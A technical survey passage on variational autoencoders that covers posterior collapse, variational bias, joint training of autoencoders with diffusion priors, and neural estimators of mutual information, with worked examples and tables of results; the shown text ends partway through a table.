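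A more flexible decoder doesn't necessarily remove the threshold. Suppose the data are −1 or 1 with equal probability, so that λ = 1. If γ is fixed at 1 or more, no decoder has a higher likelihood than one that always outputs 0. Moving part of its output from 0 to m would multiply that part's contribution to the density at the data points, on average, by exp(−m²/2γ) cosh(m/γ), which never exceeds 1 when γ is at least 1.

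### The dispute over the cause

Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) argue in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that the log-likelihood itself often encourages collapse, although collapse also minimises the KL term. They prove that, for a linear VAE, the ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the log-likelihood. If the columns of the decoder matrix W are orthogonal, an encoder with independent latents can match the true posterior, making the ELBO equal to the log-likelihood. If the columns aren't orthogonal, a small rotation of the latents raises the ELBO by narrowing its gap to the log-likelihood, which stays unchanged.

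In the linear case, learning γ removes the problem. Suppose a model with two latents starts fully collapsed on the three directions above. The best γ is their average variance, 1.75. The largest variance, 4, exceeds this, so the weight on that direction grows and the best γ falls to 0.625. The next variance, 1, now exceeds γ, so the model learns that direction too, and γ settles at 0.25.

Lucas and colleagues then nonlinearly transformed the pixel values of MNIST and trained deep autoencoders with 200 latents on the result. They counted a latent as collapsed if its KL term was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images. The table gives averages over five runs.

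| Decoder variance, fixed or initial | Collapsed, fixed | ELBO, fixed | Collapsed, learned | Final variance | ELBO, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | −1,450 | 74% | 1.32 | −1,022 |
| 1 | 27% | −1,022 | 48% | 1.18 | −1,011 |
| 0.1 | 3% | −3,697 | 29% | 1.19 | −1,025 |
| 0.01 | 0% | −38,613 | 23% | 1.19 | −1,031 |

The results followed the linear theory when the variance was fixed. When it was learned, the final variances were close together, but the share of collapsed latents depended heavily on the starting variance. The linear theory doesn't predict this, and Lucas and colleagues suggest that local optima contribute. The highest ELBO came from models with nearly half their latents collapsed, so more active latents don't mean a better model. On the CelebA faces, the pattern was less regular even with fixed variances, with 81%, 3%, 33% and 0% of latents collapsed as the variance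 fell from 10 to 0.01.

Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, attribute posterior collapse more to local optima. They add a slight nonlinearity to the linear decoder, which moves each component of Wz towards zero by α and sets it to zero if its magnitude is less than α. They prove that, for any positive α, the training objective on some datasets has both a global optimum with perfect reconstructions and a collapsed local optimum, even when the model learns γ. When the weights are close to zero, random codes almost never produce a component with magnitude above α, so small changes to the encoder and decoder do not improve the objective overall.

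Dai and colleagues also report that deeper autoencoders reconstruct their training data worse, even without a KL term. Since the best γ equals the mean squared error, poor reconstructions keep γ high. Dai and colleagues prove that a high enough γ makes the encoder output exactly the prior.

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, attribute posterior collapse to the model and the data. They prove that the exact posterior equals the prior if and only if the likelihood of the dataset is the same for every value of the latents. This follows because the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Collapse can therefore occur with exact inference and without neural networks.

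Wang and colleagues give the example of a dataset with two clusters. The model draws a cluster label, then a Gaussian code that depends on the label, and passes the code through a flexible network. One maximum-likelihood solution assigns each label to its own cluster. Another gives both labels the same distribution, which covers both clusters, so the label carries no information. They concede that an overly restrictive encoder can collapse even when the exact posterior does not. Their theorem describes collapsed models but does not cover how training reaches one.

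These explanations can each be right for different models. Comparing the ELBOs of a collapsed and an uncollapsed solution at the same γ and KL weight can distinguish them. If the collapsed solution has the higher ELBO, then γ or the KL weight is too high, or the encoder is too restrictive. If it has the lower ELBO, training has stopped at a local optimum. Nearly equal ELBOs suggest that the decoder can model the data without the latents.

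*Preventing Oversmoothing in VAE via Generalized Variance Parameterization* (Takida, Liao and colleagues, 2021) reports MNIST results for models with different decoder variances. With a variance of 1, the posterior collapsed, giving a KL term of 0.00 and a squared error of 52.74 per image. With a variance of about 0.79, the KL term was 9.39 and the squared error was 18.03. At a variance of 1, the loss is half the squared error plus the KL term, apart from a constant. This loss is 26.4 for the collapsed model and would be 18.4 for the other model, so the collapsed model was a local optimum about 8 nats worse than a solution available to the same network.

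Takida and colleagues nevertheless trace the collapse to the decoder variance. A larger variance makes the encoder add more noise to its codes, which increases the loss for any decoder whose output changes quickly with the code. When they removed the noise, the squared error at a variance of 1 was only 5.95. A high decoder variance can therefore lead training to a collapsed solution even when a better one exists.

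### Annealing, minimum rates and their costs

KL annealing starts training with a weight of 0 on the KL term and gradually raises it to 1. While the weight is below 1, the objective is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. Lucas and colleagues add that good schedules are hard to design, and that the posterior typically collapses again once ordinary training resumes. Annealing can help training avoid a poor local optimum, but it can't preserve a code that the final objective penalises. In the linear example with γ = 1.5, a KL weight of 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.75, so the direction with variance 1 survives. When the weight reaches 1, the threshold rises to 1.5 and the best w is again zero.

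Other methods force a minimum amount of information through the latents. "Free bits" ignores the gradient of a latent's KL term while that term is below a chosen threshold. Lucas and colleagues mention reports that this makes training less stable. It can also lower the ELBO. In the linear example with γ = 1.5, sending 0.5 nats through the direction with variance 1 reduces its squared error from 1 to 0.37. This raises the reconstruction term by 0.21 nats, so the ELBO falls by 0.29. With γ = 0.5, that latent already carries 0.35 nats, and raising this to 0.5 lowers the ELBO by only 0.02.

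Delta-VAEs restrict the prior and the encoder so that they can never be equal. For example, if the prior has variance 1 and the encoder's variance is fixed at 0.25, the KL term is at least 0.32 nats. But the encoder can still output the same distribution for every input, and then the code contains no information about the input. Takida and colleagues demonstrate this kind of collapse with a non-zero KL term.

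Alemi and colleagues propose choosing a target for the KL term and penalising the absolute difference from it. They tested this on data generated from a binary latent, with 0.5 nats of mutual information between the latent and the observations. Ordinary training matched the data distribution almost perfectly but had a KL term of only 0.0002. With a target of 0.5, the same model matched the distribution equally well, had a KL term of 0.4999 and recovered the two groups. This target was the true mutual information, though they think a reasonable target is usually easy to guess. Their simpler remedy is to set β below 1, but this can lower the ELBO substantially, by about 80 nats at β = 0.1 in the MNIST table.

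Wang and colleagues change the decoder so that different codes always produce different distributions, and train it with the ordinary ELBO. They report less collapse than with existing methods. Their guarantee rules out exact collapse but not near-collapse. For example, a linear decoder with w = 0.001 gives every code a different distribution, but at γ = 1.5 its latent carries less than a millionth of a nat of information.

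### How an uneven gap biases the model

In a collapsed model, the gap between the log-likelihood and the bound is zero, which can itself favour collapse when the encoder is restrictive. More generally, training favours parameters whose posteriors the encoder can match, because the gap is small there. A gap of 10 nats does no harm if it is the same for all parameters, but a much smaller gap can bias the estimates if it changes quickly with the parameters.

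Turner and Sahani studied this in time series, where q is often simplified by treating the latents at different times as independent. *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*, by Turner, Berkes and Sahani, starts with the underlying problem of fitting independent Gaussians to a correlated Gaussian. The best fit has the right means, but its variances are too small because each variance is that of one latent given all the others.

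In a long latent series with variance 1, where each value is a times the previous value plus noise, the fitted variance without any observations is (1 − a²)/(1 + a²). This is 0.105 for a = 0.9 and 0.010 for a = 0.99. The fitted variance is too small because the approximation does not carry uncertainty from one time to the next, and the error grows as a approaches 1.

The same simplification biases the parameters. Suppose two consecutive latents have variance 1 and true correlation 0.9, and we observe each with added noise of variance 1. For a model with correlation ρ, the gap is −½ log(1 − c²), where c = ρ/(2 − ρ²). With unlimited data, the averages per pair are as follows.

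| Correlation ρ | Log-likelihood | Gap | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (true) | −3.418 | 0.424 | −3.842 |
| 0.39 (highest ELBO) | −3.460 | 0.023 | −3.483 |
| 0 | −3.531 | 0 | −3.531 |

The fitted correlation is less than half the true one. Reducing ρ to 0.39 lowers the log-likelihood by 0.042 nats but shrinks the gap by 0.401. An approximate posterior that allowed the two latents to be correlated would have no gap and would recover 0.9.

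A partial improvement in q doesn't always help. Turner and Sahani found that approximations that keep some of the dependence over time can produce more bias than fully independent ones. In other models, richer approximations are necessary. In *Understanding Local Linearisation in Variational Gaussian Process State Space Models*, Cheema studies models that learn the rule by which a hidden state evolves, and proves that treating this rule and the states as independent leads to excessive bias in the estimated process noise.

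### Simple posteriors in variational autoencoders

Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks*, looked for the same bias in autoencoders whose encoders treat the latents as independent. To separate the bias from optimisation failures, they started half their runs at the true parameters and kept the run with the highest ELBO on validation data.

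The first example has two correlated measurements and a linear decoder with a triangular weight matrix. Up to a constant, the ELBO is −0.532 at the true parameters and −0.196 at its optimum, where the model no longer captures the correlation. Without the triangular restriction, the decoder could rotate its latents to make their posteriors independent without lowering the likelihood.

A flexible decoder can often avoid a posterior with several peaks in a similar way. If the data depend on |z|, both z and −z can explain each observation, so the posterior has two peaks. Another decoder can produce the same data distribution with a single-peaked posterior, and ELBO training finds it. The model then fits the data well, but its latents differ from those that generated the data. For instance, if z were a patient's condition and x the symptoms, the model would merge two conditions with the same symptoms.

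When no such alternative exists, the fitted distribution itself is less accurate. One of their datasets follows a figure of eight, where a point near the crossing could come from either strand. Another has separate clusters along a circle, and the fitted model places probability between them. An importance-weighted objective, which tightens the bound by averaging several draws inside the logarithm, fitted both datasets better with 20 draws, but still imperfectly.

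The bias also affects the decoder variance. On data with a true noise variance of 0.01, fixing the variance at that value during training and re-estimating it afterwards gave 0.014. Learning it along with the other parameters gave 0.020, twice the true value.

Selecting a model by ELBO can also give the wrong number of latents. Yacoby and colleagues generated a figure of eight from one latent and embedded it in five dimensions. The test ELBO was 0.127 with one latent, 0.260 with two and 0.234 with three, so choosing the highest would add an unnecessary latent. The average information per latent fell from 2.42 to 1.82 and then 1.30 nats. On the clusters, the ELBO also rose with more latents, but by only about 0.05, comparable to the variation between runs.

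When only some of the data had labels, the ordinary variational autoencoder learned almost the same distribution for both labels, which Yacoby and colleagues call functional collapse. The importance-weighted version, which uses a tighter bound, kept the labels apart but overfitted the few labelled examples and modelled the overall distribution worse. Yacoby and colleagues recommend regularising the decoder whenever the encoder is highly flexible.

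*Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (Procházka, 2026) examines a related penalty in networks with a distribution over the weights of their last layer. For each observation, the ELBO uses the average log-likelihood over those weights, whereas the log predictive likelihood is the logarithm of the average likelihood. By Jensen's inequality, the second quantity is at least as large, and the difference penalises spread in the predictions. This matters when the data vary more than the model's noise distribution allows.

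In controlled experiments, predictions were typically worse by tenths of a nat for Gaussian regression with a learned noise variance, and by a few nats to tens of nats for counts that varied more than a Poisson distribution permits. Procházka's first remedy for counts is to add a parameter for the extra variation. Dropping the penalty also improves predictions, but the fitted spread then describes variation in the data and no longer measures uncertainty about the weights.

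## Autoencoders trained together with a diffusion model

Most current image generators follow the two-stage plan that Dai and Wipf used, now usually with a diffusion model in the second stage. Training both stages at once would let the encoder produce codes that the diffusion model can learn easily, but the simplest way to do this rewards the encoder for shrinking all its codes towards a single point.

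### Diffusion models as priors

To train a diffusion model to remove noise, we take a clean vector z, draw Gaussian noise ε of the same size and a time t between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

z_t = t z + (1 − t) ε

The network takes z_t and t as input and predicts either z or the velocity z − ε. Training minimises the squared error. To generate a new vector, we start from pure noise and take many small steps in the predicted direction.

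*Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (Pauline, Höppe and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion model as a latent-variable model with a fixed noising process in place of a trained encoder. With the right weight on each noise level, the squared denoising errors add up to a negative ELBO, apart from constants. The data are fixed, so the network can lower the loss only by denoising better.

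Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion save computation by denoising an autoencoder's codes instead of whole images. The usual recipe is to train the autoencoder for reconstruction, with a weight of only about 10⁻⁶ on the KL term, and freeze it before training the diffusion model, which then serves as the prior over the codes. But codes that are good for reconstruction can be hard to model, which is the main reason for training the two together. The diffusion model's data then comes from an encoder that is still being trained, so the encoder can lower the denoising loss by changing the codes.

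### Why the ELBO does not reward shrinking

The KL term is the difference between a cross-entropy and an entropy:

KL(q(z | x), p(z)) = E_q[−log p(z)] − H(q(z | x))

The cross-entropy is small when the prior gives the codes high density. The entropy H(q) = E_q[−log q(z | x)] measures how spread out the encoder's distribution is for one image.

Suppose there are k latents and the encoder multiplies every code by c, including the noise in it. This multiplies the volume the codes occupy by cᵏ, so their density is divided by cᵏ and their entropy changes by k log c. A learned prior can rescale in the same way, which adds k log c to the cross-entropy too. The two changes cancel, and the decoder can undo the scaling by dividing by c, so the ELBO stays the same. With 4,096 latents, for example, shrinking the codes tenfold lowers the cross-entropy and the entropy by 9,431 nats each.

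Without the entropy term, only the benefit of shrinking remains. If the prior has an exact density, the cross-entropy goes to minus infinity as c approaches zero, as with a mixture component that narrows onto a point. A denoising loss can't fall below zero, but it too is lowest when every code is the same. If the codes are Gaussian with standard deviation c, the best possible denoiser has an expected squared error, per latent, of

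c²(1 − t)² / (t²c² + (1 − t)²)

At any fixed t below 1, this error falls as c² once c is small. The velocity error is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − t)², which gives more weight to nearly clean codes. As a result, its average over all t is πc/2, which falls more slowly than c².

| Standard deviation c | Error in clean code | Error in velocity | Change in cross-entropy | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
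| 1 | 0.500 | 1.571 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0088 | 0.157 | −2.303 | −2.303 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.016 | −4.605 | −4.605 |

Dropping the entropy also means that the objective is no longer a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The reconstruction term minus the cross-entropy equals the ELBO minus H(q), and H(q) goes to minus infinity as the encoder's distribution narrows, so the objective can exceed the log-likelihood by any amount. If an unweighted squared error replaces the cross-entropy, the total is no longer measured in nats.

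### Collapse in practice

Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Diffusion As Self-Distillation*, trained an encoder, decoder and diffusion model jointly on ImageNet photographs. The effective rank of the encoder's codes, roughly the number of directions in which they vary, fell quickly to near 1, and the reconstruction loss hardly improved.

They explain this by splitting the denoising loss into two parts. Many clean codes could have produced a given noisy one. The first part is the squared distance between the network's prediction and the average of those clean codes, and the second is their variance around that average. A better denoiser reduces only the first part, but the encoder can reduce the second by moving the codes closer together. In the Gaussian example, the second part is the formula above.

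Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *GenFirst* that a model can collapse in this way and still reconstruct images well. They first used an autoregressive prior, which predicts each part of the code from the parts before it and has an exact density. With a frozen autoencoder, the FID was 36.3 for generated images and 0.53 for reconstructions. Naive joint training worsened the generation FID to 294.9, but the reconstruction FID rose only to 0.70.

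In their analysis, the encoder's noise goes to zero while the codes for different images become nearly equal, and the decoder relies on the small differences that remain. How well the decoder can tell codes apart depends on the size of those differences relative to the noise. Codes 1 apart with noise of 0.1 are as easy to distinguish as codes 0.001 apart with noise of 0.0001, but in the second case a generator would have to place its codes with a precision of about 0.0001. This differs from posterior collapse, where the codes carry no information.

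The denoising task also becomes trivial. If every code is close to a constant a, the velocity is approximately (a − z_t)/(1 − t), which the network can compute without learning anything about images. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the naive training with SiT, a diffusion-type model that predicts velocities, it broke down numerically.

*How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same shrinkage for text. The encoder turns the internal states of a frozen GPT-2 language model into codes for a diffusion model. The reconstruction loss pushes the codes apart, while the diffusion loss pulls them together. When both losses acted on the encoder from the start, the codes quickly shrank, the diffusion loss dropped and the decoder learned poorly.

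Joint training can work. In *Stochastic and non-local closure modeling for nonlinear dynamical systems*, Dong, Yang and Wu (2025) trained autoencoders and a diffusion model together to predict the effects of unresolved scales in physical simulations. They found this more accurate than training in two phases.

### Stopping the gradient

One remedy is to keep the diffusion loss from training the encoder. After observing the collapse, Leng and colleagues did this in 2025 with REPA-E, using a stop-gradient, which treats the codes as constants when computing the gradient of the diffusion loss. The encoder instead learns from a separate loss, which aligns the diffusion model's internal features with those of a pretrained image network. Wang and Zhang point out the drawback that the diffusion loss no longer shapes the codes, as do Zheng and colleagues.

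The code appears in both the noisy input and the target of the loss. Wang and Zhang stopped the gradient only through the target. The effective rank fell more slowly, but the codes still collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the noise in the velocity target. By analogy with self-distillation, in which a network learns to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself, they argue that predictions must vary in fewer directions than their targets, and the noise varies in all directions.

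The Gaussian example suggests a more direct cause. The best velocity prediction is (m − z_t)/(1 − t), where m is the average clean code given z_t. Because this contains −z_t, the encoder can still reduce the loss by moving its codes, through the network's input instead of the target. Averaged over t, the resulting gradient shrinks the codes in every direction where their standard deviation is below 1 and stretches them where it is above 1, which would lower the effective rank. If the network predicts the clean code instead, the −z_t disappears, and the gradient pushes the codes outward in every direction.

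Wang and Zhang made that change, and training became stable. They then took the target from a slowly updated copy of the encoder and gave the main encoder masked and distorted images. Their largest model, with 205 million parameters, reached an FID of 4.25 on ImageNet after 50 passes through the data. It also learned from class labels and the features of a pretrained network, so this score doesn't isolate the effect of preventing collapse.

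### Keeping the entropy term

One fix that follows from the derivation is to restore the missing entropy term. Vahdat, Kreis and Kautz (2021) did this in the Latent Score-based Generative Model (LSGM), which trains an autoencoder and a diffusion prior together on the full ELBO. *Unified Latents (UL)* (Heek, Hoogeboom and colleagues, 2026) reports that LSGM's entropy term makes training unstable.

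They tested this by letting their own encoder learn its variance. In one setting, the learned noise quickly dropped to zero and the model became unstable. In another, where the prior modelled the codes more precisely, the encoder learned to add noise, but the estimates of the KL term varied widely. The generation FID was 1.81, compared with 1.54 when the noise was fixed.

Zheng and colleagues had more success with an explicit entropy term. They argue that naive joint training fails because it adds a strong prior loss but leaves the entropy with the KL term's old weight of 10⁻⁶. In the Gaussian example, suppose the velocity loss has weight 0.1 and both it and the entropy term are summed over the latents. The total is then lowest when the codes have a standard deviation of about 0.000006 if the entropy has weight 10⁻⁶, or 2/π (about 0.64) if it also has weight 0.1.

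Zheng and colleagues therefore give the entropy the same weight as the prior loss. With an exact-density prior, this restores the cancellation. With SiT, it keeps the codes from shrinking to a point but doesn't produce a bound, because the entropy is in nats and the prior loss is a squared error. They also keep the small KL term for SiT, because codes could otherwise grow so large that the added noise hardly disturbs them, which would again make denoising too easy.

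Even without collapse, a strong prior loss makes the encoder discard details that the decoder needs. The paper is named after its schedule, which starts with a high weight on the prior and entropy terms and later lowers it so that reconstruction can recover. With the autoregressive prior, the weight was 1 for 500 passes through the data and 0.25 for another 140. The table shows the results for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, with the SiT models measured after 80 passes.

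| Training | Autoregressive, generation FID | Autoregressive, reconstruction FID | SiT, generation FID | SiT, reconstruction FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen autoencoder | 36.33 | 0.53 | 7.90 | 0.74 |
| Joint, with entropy and schedule | 5.10 | 1.26 | 92.38 | 0.57 |
| New prior on the jointly trained codes | 5.67 | 1.26 | 3.57 | 0.57 |

The jointly trained codes were much easier to model for both priors. But SiT produced poor images until Zheng and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new SiT on its codes, so for SiT, joint training was useful mainly for learning the codes. When both autoencoders started from scratch, the method had a generation FID of 3.78, against 4.34 for REPA-E. The SiT results are partly due to feature alignment, which Zheng and colleagues borrowed from REPA-E. When training started from a standard autoencoder, the FID was 3.57 with alignment and 8.09 without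 it.

### Fixing the encoder's noise

Heek and colleagues make the entropy term constant. Their encoder outputs a single code, to which they add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The encoder can't change this noise, so the entropy is the same for every image and every setting of the encoder's weights, and leaving it out of the loss doesn't change the optimum. The diffusion prior models the codes only down to the same noise level. With the correct weight on each noise level, its loss is an upper bound on the KL term.

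The ratio of signal to noise variance at this final level is e⁵, or about 148, when the codes have a standard deviation of 1. For Gaussian codes with standard deviation c and an ideal prior, the KL term per latent is

½ log(1 + 148c²)

This equals the information that the noisy code carries about the clean one, which is 2.50 nats at c = 1, 0.45 at c = 0.1 and 0.007 at c = 0.01. Shrinking the codes still lowers the prior loss, but now the fixed noise hides the differences between them, so the decoder loses the same amount of information. If an ideal decoder needed all of it, its reconstruction term would fall by as much as the KL term, and shrinking the codes would not improve the objective.

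When Heek and colleagues reduced the noise to about 0.007, the prior could no longer model the codes accurately. Training then moved nearly all the information into the decoder, which is a diffusion model and can generate images without much help from the codes. The codes carried only 0.008 bits per pixel, compared with 0.059 in the standard model, and the reconstruction FID rose from 0.47 to 28.27.

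Meshchaninov and colleagues use the same principle for text by adding fixed noise to the decoder's input. They also train the encoder on reconstruction alone at first, then phase in the diffusion loss. The table below shows results for 128-token texts. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 Large predicts the generated text, and Mauve measures how closely generated texts match real ones. Real texts have a perplexity of 25.7 and a Mauve score of 100. Adaptive sampling chooses noise levels during training so that the loss rises evenly across them.

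| Warm-up steps | Decoder noise | Adaptive sampling | Perplexity | Mauve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no | 403.1 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | no | 171.9 | 11.8 |
| 50,000 | 1 | no | 116.7 | 67.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | yes | 702.2 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 1 | yes | 98.5 | 81.7 |
| 10,000 | 3 | yes | 66.3 | 89.1 |
| 10,000 | 4 | yes | 38.1 | 0.4 |

Neither the noise nor the warm-up was enough alone, as the first row (noise but no warm-up) and the fourth (warm-up but little noise) show. With a noise level of 4, the decoder could no longer reconstruct the text, and the output became so repetitive that GPT-2 gave it a low perplexity. Choosing the model by perplexity would therefore have selected this failed one. Freezing the encoder before training the diffusion model gave a perplexity of 152.3 and a Mauve score of 34.0, much worse than joint training with a noise level of 3.

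### Hiding information at discounted noise levels

Fixed noise works only if the prior loss gives every noise level the full weight it has in the variational bound. Diffusion models for images usually give less weight to low noise levels, where the network restores fine detail that people barely notice. This generally improves the samples and does no harm when the data are fixed. But Heek and colleagues warn that an encoder trained on such a loss can put its information at the levels with reduced weight, where the loss undercounts it.

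For example, suppose a code stores one binary choice as either +A or −A. With full weights and an ideal prior, the choice adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss for any value of A, as long as the final noise is small enough for the decoder to recover it. Much of this loss arises at high noise levels if A is large, because the choice is then visible even in very noisy codes, while nearly all of it arises at low noise levels if A is small.

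If the loss gives only a tenth of the full weight to noise levels with a standard deviation below 1, the weighted loss is about 0.37 nats for A = 1 but only 0.11 for A = 0.3. With a final noise of 0.08, the decoder can still recover the smaller signal almost perfectly. The encoder can therefore reduce this loss by encoding its information in small differences, and the weighted loss is no longer an upper bound on the KL term.

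Heek and colleagues therefore use the full weights while the encoder is training. The resulting prior produces poor samples because these weights emphasise fine detail as much as overall structure. They then freeze the encoder and train a larger diffusion model on its codes with the usual discounted weights, which is safe because the encoder can no longer adapt to them.

Discounting can also be valid while the encoder is training. Some weighted losses are equivalent to the full loss on codes with extra noise, and if the decoder receives codes with that extra noise too, small differences really do become harder to read. Heek and colleagues tried this to train everything in a single stage, but the FID was still about 4 after 400,000 steps.

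The decoder's loss does use discounted weights. The encoder can't exploit them by making the images easier to reconstruct, because the images are fixed, and the discount leaves fine detail to the decoder instead of the codes. This loss is also multiplied by about 1.3 to 1.7, because such a powerful decoder might otherwise ignore the codes. With these changes, the total loss is no longer a bound on the log-likelihood, but the prior loss still gives an upper limit on the information in the codes.

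### Results for Unified Latents

The main experiments used ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, with codes on a 32 by 32 grid. The loss factor controls how much information the codes carry. PSNR measures how closely reconstructions match the original pixels, and higher is better. "Small" and "medium" refer to the size of the second-stage diffusion model.

| Loss factor | Generation FID, medium | Generation FID, small | PSNR | Reconstruction FID | Bits per pixel |
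|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 25.7 | 0.79 | 0.035 |
| 1.5 | 1.31 | 1.54 | 27.6 | 0.47 | 0.059 |
| 1.7 | 1.38 | 1.77 | 28.9 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
| 2.1 | 1.58 | 2.38 | 30.1 | 0.27 | 0.116 |

Storing more information in the codes always improved the reconstructions, but beyond a certain point it made the generated images worse, especially with the small model. At a loss factor of 1.5, the codes for one image hold about 15,500 bits, or just under two kilobytes.

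Heek and colleagues also measured what the prior's gradient contributes by blocking it from reaching the encoder and using a weak KL term with a Gaussian prior instead. This version worked best when they reduced the number of channels in the codes from 32 to 8, but its generation FID was still 7.80, compared with 1.54 when the gradient reached the encoder. The test did not include REPA-E's alignment loss, so the result shows the effect of a plain stop-gradient rather than of REPA-E.

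On a text-to-image dataset, the generation FID was 4.1 with these codes, 6.8 with Stable Diffusion's codes and 5.0 for a diffusion model that works directly on pixels. Heek and colleagues report that their method needs less training computation than others for the same image quality, but this excludes the computation used to train the autoencoder. Their diffusion decoder also takes about ten times as much computation to run as the GAN-trained decoders that most latent diffusion models use.

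## Mutual information and density ratios estimated from samples

Heek and colleagues could limit the information in their codes because they fixed the noise themselves. For most data the densities are unknown, so researchers have to estimate mutual information from samples alone. The mutual information between two variables x and z is KL(p, q), where p is their joint distribution and q is the product of their individual distributions. Here the KL divergence is the quantity to be estimated rather than a penalty in the objective. It is zero only when x and z are independent. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ it is −½ log(1 − ρ²), or 0.83 nats at ρ = 0.9.

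### The Donsker–Varadhan bound as an estimator

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, turned the Donsker–Varadhan formula into an estimator called MINE. For any function f with finite expectations,

KL(p, q) ≥ E_p[f] − log E_q[exp f]

A neural network called the critic takes a pair (x, z) and outputs f. Each training step has three parts:

1. Take a batch of matching pairs and average the critic's outputs over them.
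2. Shuffle the z values to get approximately independent pairs, average exp f over those, and take the logarithm.
3. Subtract the second number from the first and adjust the critic to raise the result.

When the expectations are exact, the bound is valid for every critic f and is tight when f is log(p/q) plus any constant. Belghazi and colleagues found MINE markedly more accurate than a standard nearest-neighbour method in tests on 20-dimensional Gaussians.

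### A critic that memorises the pairs

The guarantee does not carry over to sample averages. Suppose we have N matching pairs and N shuffled ones, with no pair in both sets, as is normal for continuous data. Let the critic output M on every matching pair and 0 on every shuffled one. The estimate is

M − log 1 = M

A flexible network can make M as large as it likes, so the estimate has no limit whatever the true value is.

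Suppose x and z are independent, so the mutual information is zero. A critic outputs M = 20 in small regions around the training pairs, with a total probability of one in a million, and 0 everywhere else. The training estimate is 20 nats. The exact value of the bound is −6.2 nats, because exp 20, about 485 million, outweighs the regions' tiny probability. Held-out pairs almost always miss the regions, so the critic outputs 0 on them and the estimate is 0.

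Held-out data can reveal memorisation but not every overestimate. Let x take one of 100 equally common values and let z = x, so that the mutual information is log 100, or 4.61 nats. A critic that outputs 10 when x and z agree and 0 otherwise has learned the right rule, and its exact bound is 4.60. But two independent draws agree only 1% of the time, so a batch of 32 independent pairs, whether new or used in training, contains no agreement about 72% of the time, and the estimate is then 10. If one pair agrees, the estimate is 3.46.

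By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, so the estimate is too high on average. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes MINE's estimates as neither upper nor lower bounds. In the 100-value example, raising M by 1 raises the estimate by 1 in 72% of batches and hardly changes it in the others, so gradient ascent on the batch estimates would keep raising M even with unlimited new data.

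Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias by replacing the batch average of exp f, in the gradient, with a moving average over many batches. Poole and colleagues show that the resulting gradient belongs to a different bound, which uses the inequality log u ≤ u/a + log a − 1 for any positive a. Setting a = e gives the NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan:

KL(p, q) ≥ E_p[f] − E_q[exp(f − 1)]

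It contains no logarithm of an average, so for a fixed critic its estimate on new data is, on average, a lower bound. A critic can still memorise the training data by outputting M on matching pairs and a very negative number on shuffled ones.

### Drifting and exploding outputs

Choi and Lee (2020), in *Combating the Instability of Mutual Information-based Losses via Regularization*, trained critics on a uniformly distributed discrete variable paired with itself. With batches of 100, MINE's estimate settled but its critic's outputs kept drifting, because adding a constant to the critic changes both terms of the bound equally and leaves the estimate unchanged. The NWJ bound has no such free constant, and its critic did not drift. With batches of 32, both estimates diverged.

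They trace the explosion to pairs that never occur in the joint distribution. These pairs appear only in the second term, so training always pushes their outputs down. The first term pushes the outputs of matching pairs up, and the second only occasionally pushes them down.

Their remedy subtracts λ(log A − C)² from MINE's objective, where A is the batch average of exp f and C is a chosen constant. This stopped both the drift and the explosion in their experiments. It works in the 100-value example because a large M makes log A large in every batch where x and z agree, and the squared penalty then grows faster than M. However, the critic can still memorise a fixed dataset. With C = 0, a critic that outputs M on matching pairs and 0 on shuffled ones has log A = 0, so the penalty is zero.

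### The contrastive ceiling

Contrastive estimators take K matching pairs and score each one against the alternatives in the batch:

average over i of log [ exp f(x_i, z_i) / ((1/K) Σ_j exp f(x_i, z_j)) ]

The numerator also appears in the sum in the denominator, so the ratio cannot exceed the batch size K and the estimate cannot exceed log K. For K = 256, the limit is 5.5 nats. An estimate of 10 nats would need a batch of more than 22,000. Poole and colleagues proved that the average over new batches is a lower bound on the mutual information.

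The ceiling limits how much memorisation can inflate the estimate, but it doesn't prevent memorisation. A critic that outputs a large M on the training pairs and 0 on all others scores almost exactly log K, even if x and z are independent. Poole and colleagues also construct a bound that interpolates between the contrastive and NWJ bounds, with a ceiling of log(K/α). Setting α = 0.01 raises the ceiling for K = 256 to 10.2 nats but also increases the variance.

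### Variance that grows exponentially

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, show that even a perfect critic would not make the estimates reliable. The ratio p/q averages exactly 1 under q, but its average over n samples has a variance of at least

(exp KL(p, q) − 1) / n

The 100-value example attains this limit, since the ratio is 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so the variance is 99/n. At 10 nats and n = 64, the variance is at least 344, and reducing it to 1 takes about 22,000 samples. The same limit applies directly to the NWJ estimate. For MINE, which takes a logarithm, the theorem gives this rate only as n becomes large.

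Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, clips exp f between exp(−τ) and exp τ in the second term. They compared estimators on pairs of correlated 20-dimensional Gaussians, with batches of 64. In the "cubed" version they cubed every value of one variable, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. The table gives the results for a true mutual information of 10 nats.

| Estimator | Gaussian, bias | Gaussian, variance | Cubed, bias | Cubed, variance |
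|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 5.89 | 0.00 | 5.99 | 0.01 |
| NWJ | 2.97 | 99.0 | 4.70 | 3.23 |
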